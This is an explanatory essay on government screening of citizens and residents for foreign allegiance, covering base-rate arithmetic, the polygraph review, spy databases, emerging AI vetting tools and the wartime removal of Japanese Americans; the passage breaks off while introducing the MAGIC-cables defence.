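# AI screening of citizens for foreign allegiance during national security crises

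## What screening for foreign allegiance is, and the steps it goes through

Screening for foreign allegiance means sorting through a population, most of whom are not under suspicion, to find people who may be loyal to a foreign power and should be investigated further. Governments have done it mostly during wars and security scares, when officials feared spies and saboteurs they could not identify. They have sorted people by descent, the organizations they joined, the people they telephoned and their answers to questionnaires. Some agencies now give related work to software. The Pentagon says computers will check the academics it funds for ties to China, as Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*. The U.S. Transportation Department uses AI to check research grant applicants for links to foreign adversaries, according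 to Graham (2026) in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*.

A screening system flags individual people for inquiry or action. A flag is not a finding of disloyalty, though people who receive one have often suffered as if it were.

### Allegiance, ties and acts

Allegiance is loyalty that a person owes or gives to a state. The law determines what loyalty a person owes. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), for example, that an American citizen owes allegiance to the United States wherever he or she lives. But the loyalty a person gives is a state of mind, which nobody can observe. The same court called loyalty "a matter of the heart and mind" in *Ex Parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944). American officials who decide on security clearances use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which state that there is "no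 positive test for allegiance," only negative indicators.

Screening programs look for disloyalty or for acts of espionage and sabotage, such as copying a document or wrecking a machine. But they mostly measure foreign ties, such as a grandmother in Kabul, a paper written with a laboratory in Shanghai, or a flat in Minsk, because ties leave records, while disloyalty and hostile acts mostly don't.

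Screening can err both in inferring loyalty from a person's ties and in predicting their actions from that loyalty. In *Endo*, the justices reasoned that a loyal person is by definition not a spy or saboteur. That does not mean every disloyal person is a spy. The clearance guidelines also cast doubt on the justices' claim, since they treat foreign relatives as a concern partly because a foreign government could use them to pressure someone. A person under such pressure might pass secrets while wishing the country well.

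The treason case *Cramer v. United States* (1945) distinguishes contact with an enemy from aid and allegiance to one. In June 1942 FBI agents watched Anthony Cramer, an American citizen, drink and talk at length with two German saboteurs in New York. A jury convicted him of treason, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that treason requires both adherence to the enemy and an act that gives the enemy aid and comfort. A citizen who only sympathizes with the enemy therefore does not commit treason, nor does one who harms the war effort without intending to betray anybody. The agents had seen Cramer meet the men, but they had no proof that he gave them information or shelter, "or even paid for their drinks." Cramer had also taken about $3,600 from one of them for safekeeping. The justices considered this much more telling, but the prosecution had withdrawn that charge for lack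 of adequate proof. The Court also said that direct testimony can never prove a person's state of mind, so courts have to infer it from conduct.

People have tried to detect thoughts directly from the body instead of inferring them. The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and similar signals, but the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that the fear and anxiety it picks up also occur in people who are telling the truth. Critics say newer AI tools that scan voices and faces lack scientific backing, according to Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026).

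### How screening differs from an investigation

Screening starts from a population and has no particular event to explain, whereas an ordinary investigation starts from evidence, such as a missing file or a name given by an informant. The polygraph report illustrates the difference with the questions an examiner can ask. After a theft, the examiner can ask whether the person took the file home yesterday, and it is clear which facts would make the answer true. In screening, the examiner has to ask something like whether the person ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and both of them may be unsure what counts as a yes.

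The law often treats this distinction as important. The FBI needs facts that reasonably indicate a crime or a threat before it opens a full investigation, but its agents may make lighter checks, called assessments, without them. The distinction still causes disputes. In the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), a former FBI analyst alleges that senior officials told the bureau in 2025 to investigate people solely for protesting against immigration enforcement, contrary to the bureau's own policy.

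### The steps

Programs of very different kinds have gone through much the same steps, though not always in this order.

1. A trigger. An attack, a war or a spy scandal persuades a government that hidden agents are at large. Some triggers are duller: the Pentagon's present plan followed an inspector general's finding that two staff members could not vet 27,000 research awards.
2. A list of people. Officials decide who belongs to the population, for example everyone living in a coastal zone, or all federal employees. The screen cannot flag anyone who is missing from the list.
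3. Criteria, the rules that settle which facts count against a person.
4. A score or a sort. Clerks or software combine the criteria into a number or a category. Where there is only one criterion, this step takes no work at all.
5. A threshold, the score at which a person gets a flag. Somebody has to choose it, and a lower threshold catches more real agents and more innocent people with them.
6. Adjudication, in which an official or a board decides what the flag means for the person flagged. The clearance guidelines tell adjudicators to weigh the whole of a person's life, favorable facts included, and then to resolve any doubt in favor of national security.
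7. A penalty, which may be a lost job, a refused grant, a cancelled visa or detention. In 1942 the U.S. Army imposed the penalty first, removing Japanese Americans from their homes before any official had tried to tell the loyal from the disloyal.
8. Review by someone who did not make the decision, or no review. The clearance guidelines provide for review proceedings but disclaim any intention to create a right to go to court. Mitsuye Endo did get to court, and won her release sixteen months after the agency holding her had cleared her.

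One clearance case shows why adjudication should be a separate step. In June 2017 the Department of Defense (2017) sent an applicant a formal statement of concern about ties to Afghanistan. The applicant answered within three weeks, asked for a hearing, and won eligibility for access to sensitive information. The flag had correctly identified the applicant's ties, but the applicant was still an acceptable risk.

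Software can do the fourth step quickly and cheaply, and it can draft the sixth. People disagree about whether it should go that far. David Cattler, a former head of the U.S. agency that vets people for clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but are there to support human analysts, who must assess context and intent.

### Three kinds of criterion

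An ancestry criterion selects people by descent, birthplace, nationality, religion or a stand-in for these. The exclusion order that removed Endo from Sacramento used only ancestry, covering "all persons of Japanese ancestry, both alien and non-alien." The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, but it treated people of German and Italian descent as individuals, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *The Question of Loyalty*. The National Park Service's *Loyalty* reports that General John DeWitt, who issued the exclusion orders, said in a January 1943 telephone call that it was "just impossible" to determine the loyalty of Japanese people by investigation. DeWitt took this as a reason to presume that one whole group was disloyal, but if he was right, it would be an argument against sorting anyone by loyalty.

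A contact criterion selects people by whom they know, call or work with. One example is a rule that flags anyone who regularly phones a relative in a hostile country. Membership of an organization is also a contact criterion, because it shows whom a person associates with.

A conduct criterion selects people by something they did or a document they hold. A clear example would be failing to report a foreign affiliation on a form that asks for it.

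Real rules mix the three, and a rule of one kind can have the same effect as a rule of another. The clearance guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin, but they also tell adjudicators to consider contacts with relatives abroad and the country where those relatives live. People with family in Iran are mostly of Iranian descent, so data on family contacts can serve as a proxy for national origin. A proxy is a permitted data field that carries much the same information as a forbidden one. Current Pentagon rules for research grants try to separate contact from conduct. Officials cannot deny an American researcher funding just for having written a paper with a scientist based in China, and they must look at what the researcher disclosed about outside money and positions.

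### Counting the errors

Screening can go wrong by flagging someone it isn't looking for (a false positive) or by failing to flag someone it is looking for (a false negative). The National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs would justify. It set the threshold for flagging someone low enough to catch 80 percent of the spies.

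| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Everyone else | 1,598 (false positives) | 8,392 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,606 | 8,394 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened people who actually belong to the group being sought, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged, here 8 out of 1,606, or about one in 200. The National Research Council explains that the number of errors of each kind depends on the test's accuracy, its threshold and the base rate. With a stricter threshold for flagging people, the same imaginary test flags only 41, and 8 of the 10 spies pass.

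No real program can fill in this table with confidence, because an undetected agent looks like a loyal employee and a person wrongly flagged may never get the chance to prove it. The numbers also depend on what the screen is supposed to find. The Afghan case above was a correct flag if the target was foreign ties, but a false positive if the target was a person who could not be trusted with secrets. A program can therefore report excellent precision by counting every flagged person with foreign ties as a correct flag.

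### What a classifier and a language model do with a file

A machine-learning classifier is a formula that a computer fits to past examples. Its builders collect the records of people whose status they think they know and label each one, say "agent" or "not agent." They turn the records into numbers, such as trips abroad in the past year or the share of calls to a given country. The computer adjusts the weight on each number until the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The formula then gives each new person a score, and the system flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Nobody has to specify what makes a person suspicious, and any number that correlates with the label can gain weight, including a proxy for ancestry.

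The labels are the weak point in this kind of screening. Data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records, works well for banks because they have many confirmed frauds to learn from. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that the same methods were much less useful against terrorists, because so little was known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity. The models have changed completely since then, but there are presumably still few confirmed spies to train them on.

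A large language model can screen people without first being trained on labeled examples of spies. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions. An official can give it a person's unprocessed file, including publications, emails and travel forms, and ask it to list any ties to a foreign military and rate the concern from one to five. The rating depends on the model's training and the wording of the request, and the error rate on this task is unknown until somebody measures it. The model will normally give reasons too, but these are also generated text and may not describe what produced the rating.

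### The programs, and whom they screened

- 1939–1940, Britain: tribunals sort German and Austrian residents by supposed risk. Non-citizens.
- 1942–1946, United States: the removal and detention of about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry. Both; 62 percent were citizens, according to *Internment of Japanese Americans*.
- 1943, United States: loyalty questionnaires for the people in those camps. Both.
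- 1947 onward, United States: loyalty checks on federal employees. Citizens, with few exceptions.
- 2001–2015, United States: bulk collection of telephone records by the National Security Agency. Both.
- 2002–2011, United States: special registration of men from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. Non-citizens.
- 2018–2022, United States: the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. Both Chinese nationals and Chinese Americans, according to the Brennan Center's *National Security & Profiling of Asian Americans* (2023).
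- 2025 onward, United States: AI-assisted review of foreign students' social media. Non-citizens.
- 2026, United States: automated checks on researchers who receive or seek federal money. Both, since what puts a person on the list is the funding.

Evidence about non-citizens is relevant to citizens because much of the screening process is the same for both. A name can be matched to the wrong record regardless of its owner's citizenship, and when real targets are rare, most of the people flagged in either group are false positives. Citizenship has also not always exempted people from screening. The 1942 order covered people both "alien and non-alien".

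The evidence from visa holders applies less well to citizens at the later steps. A government can cancel a foreigner's visa or deport the holder, and it has no such power over its own citizens, who can usually demand more proof and a fuller hearing before they lose anything comparable. Endo won her case, but the ruling covered only citizens whose loyalty the government conceded. Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* finds AI surveillance combined with disregard for due process in immigration enforcement. If the records are similar, a tool's error rate on visa holders is a fair first guess at its error rate on citizens, but it is much harder to infer how often those errors would lead to a penalty.

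## Why a search for rare disloyalty flags mostly innocent people

Foreign agents are so rare in any large population that even an accurate screen flags far more innocent people than agents. The arithmetic is the same whether clerks, a polygraph or a language model does the screening.

### The formula

Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people, 10 of whom are agents, so the base rate, p, is 0.001 percent. Suppose also that the screen flags 90 percent of the agents (the detection rate, s) and 1 percent of everyone else (the false positive rate, f). Both rates are generous for something as hard to observe as loyalty.

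The screen flags 9 of the 10 agents and about 10,000 (1 percent) of the other 999,990 people. So 9 of the roughly 10,009 people flagged are agents, or about one in 1,100.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Flagged agents make up a share ps of the population, and flagged innocent people make up a share (1 − p)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

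When agents are very rare, most of the people flagged are innocent. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would catch one more agent but still flag the same 10,000 innocent people, so only a lower false positive rate helps much. For half the flags to be correct while the screen still catches 9 of the 10 agents, it could flag only 9 of the 999,990 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 0.0009 percent.

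More than 99 percent of the flags would still be wrong even if officials had underestimated the number of agents tenfold. With 100 agents instead of 10, the screen would flag 90 of them along with the same 10,000 innocent people.

### How strong the evidence has to be

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of agents for each person who is not one. A flag multiplies the odds by s/f, the likelihood ratio:

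posterior odds = prior odds × s/f

In the example, the likelihood ratio is 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90. The odds that a random person is an agent start at 1 to 99,999, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 1,111. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of about 100,000.

No single sign of disloyalty comes close to that, but several signs together might. A second test as good as the first, applied only to the people already flagged, would bring the odds of guilt to about 1 to 12. A third would bring them to about 7 to 1, and on average seven of the ten agents would still be flagged. The best argument for screening as a first step is that it narrows a million people to ten thousand and keeps most of the agents.

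The argument depends on the tests being independent, so that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. If three scores all rise because someone has a brother in Tehran, they count the same evidence three times. The argument also depends on having a good second test. Doctors screen for rare diseases with crude tests because they can follow up with better ones, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining methods in this way.

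### When ancestry is informative and still useless

Suppose that 5 of the 10 agents belong to a minority of 10,000 people. A member of the minority is then 50 times as likely as the average person to be an agent. Few social statistics show an association that strong, but still only one member in 2,000 is an agent. A government that detained the whole group would lock up 9,995 innocent people and leave half the agents free.

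A defender of profiling could propose using ancestry together with the test. If the government gives the 90 percent test only to the minority, it catches four or five agents and flags about 100 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 23 is correct, which is far better than one in 1,100. But the government never looks at the five agents outside the minority, and every false suspicion falls on people within it. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the rule would recruit outside the minority.

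Officials would have to infer that the group held half the agents by looking at the agents they had already caught. If they had mostly been investigating that minority, most of the agents they caught would belong to it.

### The polygraph review

A National Research Council committee reviewing polygraph tests of staff at the U.S. Energy Department's nuclear laboratories illustrated the same problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees and 10 spies. It compared a low, "suspicious" threshold with a high, "friendly" one. The last two rows below are calculated from the committee's counts.

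| | "Suspicious" threshold | "Friendly" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |

At the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. The accuracy figure is misleading because a test that passed everybody would score 99.9 percent.

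The committee thought the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth well above chance when examiners asked about a specific event, but it warned against assuming that a test good enough for criminal cases is good enough for screening. If half of a group of suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail the committee's hypothetical test are guilty. When the employees take the same test, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who fail are innocent of spying. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, which the committee found to matter much more than accuracy or the threshold. It added that the same conclusions apply to any method of similar accuracy, which would include an AI system.

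Testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives, but a given flag is just as likely to be wrong unless the smaller group contains a higher share of spies. The committee was therefore more open to what it called focused screening. Its example was sorting detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, who were not U.S. citizens. A sizable proportion of them might have belonged to al-Qaeda, and examiners could ask about training camps that few outsiders had seen.

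False positives also did damage inside the agencies. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The committee also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may react to the test the way liars are expected to. If so, the false positive rate varies by group and is highest for the people already under the most suspicion.

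The committee concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. It accepted that the tests might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe they work. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped using them for screening without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

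### How to spread a limited number of checks

Airport guards and police at roadblocks cannot examine everyone. If they check people in proportion to how risky they seem, and keep no memory of whom they have already checked, they do no better than if they chose at random. The physicist William Press proved this in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009).

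Suppose there is one agent among N people. Person i has probability pᵢ of being the agent, and each check picks that person with probability qᵢ. If person i is the agent, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the expected number of checks is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the whole population. Choosing people uniformly at random sets every qᵢ to 1/N, and the sum is N. Checking in proportion to risk sets qᵢ equal to pᵢ, which makes every term 1, so the sum is again N. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone nine times as likely to be the agent should be checked three times as often.

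Suppose the same population of a million contains one agent, who is as likely to be among the 10,000 members of the minority as among the 990,000 other people. Each member of the minority is then 99 times as likely to be the agent as each person outside it.

| Policy | Share of checks on the minority | Average checks to find the agent |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000,000 |
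| By the square root of risk | 9% | about 600,000 |

Under the proportional policy, guards would waste effort by stopping each member of the minority 50 times on average before they found the agent. The fact that innocent people vastly outnumber terrorists would not produce Press's result on its own, although Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* gave that as the explanation.

A government screening a database can search faster than Press's square-root rule allows, because software can record which people on a list it has already examined. The fastest search checks each person once, starting with the riskiest. In this example it needs about 255,000 checks on average, compared with 500,000 in random order. Ancestry could therefore speed up a computerized search if the risk estimates were right, but nobody has trustworthy estimates of who is likely to be a spy. Press also considered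 checks that sometimes fail to recognize the agent, which is true of any check for allegiance. A searcher with a list then has to recheck people who have already passed, so the list gives less of an advantage over the square-root rule.

### A real check of 627,000 people

Governments seldom publish both how many people they screened and how many they found. Taiwan did in 2025, when it told soldiers, civil servants and public-school teachers to sign affidavits that they held no Chinese identity papers. They were Taiwanese citizens and could lose their citizenship for holding a Chinese passport.

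The Taipei Times (2025) reported that 99.79 percent of the 627,000 people who had to sign did so. The government identified two people with Chinese citizenship and 102 with Chinese residence permits, or about one person in 6,000. Neither status proves disloyalty. A residence permit may only mean that its holder once lived or worked in China.

One of the two was a sailor in the navy's 168th Fleet. The Taipei Times reported that his mother, who was born in China, had applied for a Chinese identity card on his behalf, and that he had held it for ten years without knowing. He reported the card once he learned of it, and the government helped him keep his nationality. The military still moved him to a job with no access to sensitive information, according to the newspaper. A rule about documents counts as a conduct criterion, and the sailor met it because of something his mother did.

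The count of permit holders is not a base rate for agents, and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because most or all of the permit holders may be loyal. It could be too low because an agent would have every reason to sign a false statement, and the second round of the survey found its 27 permit holders through their own affidavits.

About 1,300 people had not signed the pledge, more than ten times the number found with papers. Some may have objected on principle or missed the deadline. After the first round ended, an unnamed source told the Taipei Times that agencies would mark the records of people who had refused and re-examine their eligibility for employment. The largest group under suspicion would then be people about whom the check had found nothing. In July 2026 an official told Taiwan's legislature that 99.8 percent of civil servants had made the pledge, according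 to Focus Taiwan's *台湾の公務員99.8％が「中国の身分証や旅券」保有せずと誓約 政府調査* (2026).

### What records of American spies show

Foreign ties do give some information about who might spy. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Katherine Herbig (2017) studied 209 U.S. citizens who had committed espionage or related offenses, most of them convicted. She compiled the data for PERSEREC, a Pentagon personnel security research center. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 23 were naturalized citizens, a far higher share than in the population. At least 31 had relatives abroad, and 39 had foreign business or professional acquaintances. Divided loyalty, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, was the main motive for 24 of them, almost as many as the 25 who spied mainly for money.

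An earlier edition of the study made the trend look stronger. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, that edition found that divided loyalty was the main motive in about half of the cases since 1990, and the counterintelligence official Joel Brenner called this a problem not seen on such a scale since the American Revolution. With more cases, the share fell to about a third.

Foreign ties can plausibly be linked to disloyalty, since a relative abroad can supply a motive, an introduction to a recruiter or a means of blackmail. For a few posts with access to the most damaging secrets, it may be reasonable to ask about such ties and accept more false positives, because a missed spy does more harm there and the person turned down loses a particular job, not their liberty.

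Screening a whole population this way is much harder to justify. Two-thirds of Herbig's recent spies were born in the United States, so a rule aimed at naturalized citizens would have missed most of them. A dataset of spies alone also cannot show how useful a sign is, because the likelihood ratio depends partly on how common the sign is among everyone else. Of the recent spies, 58 percent had foreign acquaintances. For that sign to give a precision of one half in the million-person example, only about six innocent people in the million could have a foreign acquaintance, but millions of Americans have one.

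Foreign ties also differ from foreign ancestry. Of the 44 recent spies born in the United States, 19 had foreign business or professional connections. Screening for foreign contacts would have flagged these 19 people, whom a rule based on birthplace would have missed.

A larger dataset shows a stronger association but defines spying much less clearly. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 1,485 people, including non-citizens, identified as spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born. The yearly chance of committing such a crime and being discovered was about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person and 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American, a sixfold difference. Even a likelihood ratio of six, which is somewhat too high, would only raise odds of 1 to 99,999 to about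 1 to 17,000.

Much of Nowrasteh's dataset has little to do with allegiance. Arms-export violations make up about two-thirds of the offenses against the government, and many of the 172 people born in Mexico had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals. He concluded that foreign-born spies posed too little danger to justify banning immigration from China, though he supported excluding individuals who pose a threat. Both datasets include only people the authorities noticed, so watching immigrants more closely would by itself make them look more dangerous.

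### Why missed agents stay out of sight

A person wrongly flagged may complain or go to court, but a missed agent keeps quiet, and other evidence can take decades to turn up. Of the 209 spies Herbig studied, 56 had careers of five years or more. Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for about thirty years. For much of that time he worked at the State Department with a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance, and his clearance would have counted as a correct vetting decision.

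James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, had traveled to China, met a contact there and exchanged dozens of emails with him, yet he regained a Top Secret clearance in 2001. The FBI came across Fondren by luck in 2008, when it arrested his friend Tai Shen Kuo at Fondren's house. Agents had found Kuo's name in another suspect's address book. The FBI reached both men by following leads from one suspect to the next, not by screening a population.

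Long spying careers have become less common among the people caught, falling from 37 percent of cases that began before 1980 to 18 percent of those that began in 1990 or later. Herbig calls this heartening, but some of the fall may be an illusion, because the database doesn't include a person who started spying in 2005 and has never been caught.

An agency can therefore learn its false positive rate much more easily than its detection rate. Nearly everyone it screens is innocent, so the share of people it flags is a close estimate of its false positive rate. To measure its detection rate, it would need to test the screen on a good number of known agents, which it doesn't have. An agency can truthfully report that it flags very few people and knows of no agent it has missed, but both statements would also be true of a program that flagged nobody. In the million-person example, such a program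 would classify 99.999 percent of the population correctly.

Passing a screen can give false comfort. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that a person who passes is "cleared." In its example with a "friendly" threshold, which flags few innocent people, one employee in 1,000 is a spy before the test, compared with about one in 1,245 among those who pass. The committee judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off over some 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests in that time without trying to beat them.

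A screen limited to people with security clearances would not have covered many spies. Of Herbig's 67 recent cases, 29 held no clearance when they began spying. Some had an accomplice with access to secrets, others worked from memory after leaving a job, and several passed on information that was never classified.

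## Screening by ancestry

Ancestry is easy to screen for because governments already hold the data. Censuses, residents' registers and visa files record birthplace and nationality, so officials can list a whole group within weeks without knowing anything else about its members. The table shows five such sweeps.

| Sweep | Whom it covered | People flagged | Agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. removal, 1942 | Citizens and non-citizens of Japanese ancestry | About 120,000 | No documented spy or saboteur on the West Coast |
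| British internment, 1940 | German, Austrian and Italian nationals | About 27,000 | No fifth column came to light |
| German data search, 2001–2003 | Mainly foreign men who had studied in Germany | 31,988 records | None |
| U.S. special registration, 2002–2003 | Non-citizen men from 25 countries | About 83,000 inside the country | A few alleged links to terrorism, no known terrorism conviction |
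| U.S. arrests, June 2025 | Iranian nationals | 220 | Some alleged ties, no plot announced |

### The removal of Japanese Americans

In December 1941 the government had Census Bureau counts of how many people of Japanese descent lived in each area, but it first used lists of named people whom the FBI and naval intelligence considered dangerous.

The best account of what followed is *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, an inquiry that Congress ordered in 1980. Its chapter *Executive Order 9066* describes how the FBI had sorted suspect foreign residents into three classes. Class A covered the leaders of cultural and assistance organizations, and class B covered people thought slightly less suspicious. Class C covered members of and donors to ethnic groups, as well as Japanese-language teachers and Buddhist clergy. The FBI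 was therefore judging people by their contacts within groups it had already chosen by nationality. By February 16, 1942, the Justice Department held 2,192 Japanese, 1,393 Germans and 264 Italians. Most of the people with anything on file against them were already in custody three days later, when President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the Army to exclude anyone it chose from the West Coast.

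The Army needed to know where everybody else lived in order to remove them. The census law of 1929 prohibited the Census Bureau from showing individual returns to outsiders or using them to anyone's detriment. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* traces how that protection ended. The Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies first proposed opening the returns to investigators in 1939, but the census director resisted and the bill failed. His successor, J. C. Capt, lobbied for the change, and Congress passed it in March 1942.

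The Army could plan the removal from the West Coast without names because it used counts of people of "Japanese race" by city block. Anderson and Seltzer call such figures "meso data", which identify no individual but are detailed enough to find and target a group. A confidentiality rule that covered only names would not have protected anyone there.

In 1943 the bureau did release names, giving the Secret Service a list of 76 people of Japanese descent living around Washington, D.C., according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. The request met so little red tape that Seltzer suspected there had been others, he told Scientific American in *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Lawmakers restored confidentiality in 1947. In 2003 the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security small-area counts of Arab Americans.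 The department said it wanted them for airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call absurd.

### What the intelligence services advised

None of the government's main intelligence sources recommended removing everyone. Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who collected intelligence for an adviser to Roosevelt, toured the coast in the fall of 1941. In *Japanese on the West Coast* (Munson, 1941), he wrote bluntly about possible disloyalty but judged the community loyal on the whole. He thought few people could reasonably be suspected, and not demonstrably more than in other ethnic groups.

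Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence had worked in Japan, built a network of Japanese American informants and burgled the Japanese consulate to help break a spy ring. In January 1942 he estimated that about 3 percent of ethnic Japanese in the United States, or 3,500 people, could act as saboteurs or agents, and he believed the authorities could identify them individually. Even if all 3,500 had been real agents living on the West Coast, the Army would have removed about 34 people for each agent. Ringle was only estimating how many people might act for Japan, so the real ratio was much higher.

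FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover also thought that nobody had made the case for mass removal, and he attributed the demand for it to political pressure. The FBI's San Francisco field office dismissed the idea, but the San Diego and Seattle offices strongly favored it. Hoover doubted that American-born Japanese would stay loyal during an invasion, but he still recommended watching suspects and detaining people only on individual evidence.

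Japan had good reason not to rely on people whom Americans already suspected. Irving Mayfield, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, later reasoned that Japanese spymasters might use only ethnic Japanese, only other people, or a mixture, and that nobody could say which without evidence. Ringle's burglary had shown that Japan employed white agents. The commission found that most of the few people convicted on the mainland as illegal agents of Japan were not ethnic Japanese. Screening for Japanese ancestry would also have missed Bernard Kuehn, a German paid by Japan who was one of the few foreign residents tried for war-related crimes in Hawaii.

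### The case General DeWitt made

John DeWitt, the general in charge of the West Coast, had no evidence of sabotage and treated that as a bad sign. Some members of Congress made the same argument, saying that disloyal residents must be waiting for a raid or an invasion. This reasoning cannot be right, because an act of sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, so weeks without one had to be at least slight evidence against it.

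DeWitt also cited signals to enemy submarines, but the Federal Communications Commission investigated and could not substantiate them. Its staff reported that the Army and Navy were mistaking each other's radio broadcasts for Japanese ones. The FBI had seized weapons from Japanese homes, but most were items any law-abiding household might own. Hoover mocked the Army for an earlier alarm over power lines that cattle had damaged by scratching their backs.

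Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, gave Congress maps of land owned by Japanese families near dams, power lines and other sensitive sites. The commission's chapter *Exclusion and Evacuation* notes that nobody made a similar map of land owned by Italians, and that such a map would probably have looked just as alarming. Nobody had shown that saboteurs were more likely than other farmers to own land near these sites.

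The Army's conduct suggests that it doubted the danger of sabotage. At first it told people of Japanese descent to leave the coastal zone and settle wherever they liked. A saboteur could have moved to Idaho or Wyoming, which also had dams and railroads. Only 2,005 of the roughly 107,500 people in the zone reported leaving in the first three weeks, and the Army turned to compulsory removal.

### Hawaii as a comparison

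Hawaii had about 158,000 residents of Japanese ancestry, more than a third of its population, and Japan had already attacked it. Hawaii's authorities detained people selectively. Washington repeatedly pressed them to detain more, and at one point officials discussed moving 100,000 people. The local commander, General Delos Emmons, resisted mainly on practical grounds, since over 90 percent of the islands' carpenters were of Japanese ancestry and he needed them to rebuild the defenses.

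According to the commission's chapter *Hawaii*, the authorities took fewer than 2,000 ethnic Japanese into custody during the war. *Barbed-Wire Beaches* (Rosenfeld, 2011) shows that this count is too low. Rosenfeld cites 2,092 ethnic Japanese civilians sent to mainland camps and about 300 more held on Oahu, together roughly 1.5 percent of Hawaii's ethnic Japanese population. He also counts 130 Germans and Italians. The prewar lists behind the first arrests included American citizens, 43 of whom were in custody within two days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

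Naval intelligence, Army intelligence and the FBI all concluded that nobody had committed sabotage during the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese spies had operated on Oahu before the attack, some attached to the consulate. On the island of Niihau, a resident of Japanese descent helped a Japanese pilot who crash-landed after the raid, and American officials cited the incident as a reason to doubt the loyalty of Japanese residents. But no wave of sabotage followed in the years when nearly all of Hawaii's Japanese residents remained free.

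Rosenfeld argues that martial law made mass internment in Hawaii redundant, and he warns against treating the case as a story of tolerance. The Army closed the civil courts, censored the mail, imposed a curfew and fingerprinted every civilian over six. The strictest controls applied to everyone and the detentions were mostly individual, which suggests that the ancestry criterion added little. Because the controls were so extensive, Hawaii is weak evidence that a government can safely do nothing.

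### What the commission found

The commission heard more than 750 witnesses over 20 days of hearings. Its *Summary* states that no American citizen of Japanese ancestry or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast had committed a documented act of espionage or sabotage. The commission blamed the removal on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership."

Confinement in camps does not explain the absence of sabotage in the months between Pearl Harbor and the removal, when almost all the suspects were still at home and the coast was at its most vulnerable. It also does not explain the absence of sabotage in Hawaii, where there was no mass removal. Some spying may have gone undocumented, as in any population.

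Families lost farms, shops and careers, and could take only what they could carry. In the camps, each family lived in a tar-papered barrack, in one room no larger than 20 by 24 feet, and professional workers were paid $19 a month. In 1943 the government began to review the inmates' loyalty by questionnaire, which let some of them leave. That spring the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff concluded that there was no longer a military reason to keep loyal citizens off the coast. The government kept the ban until December 1944. Roosevelt decided to lift it at his first cabinet meeting after the presidential election, and the commission could find no explanation for the delay except politics.

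### The argument from decoded cables

Some writers still defend the removal by citing MAGIC, the American code name for decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. David Lowman, a former National Security Agency officer, made the argument in the 1980s, and the journalist Michelle Malkin revived it in 2004. In the cables, Tokyo told its consulates in 1941 to recruit second-generation Japanese Americans, and the Los Angeles consulate reported having contacts among them. These writers argue that officials could not prosecute the spies without revealing that they had broken the code, so they had to move everyone.

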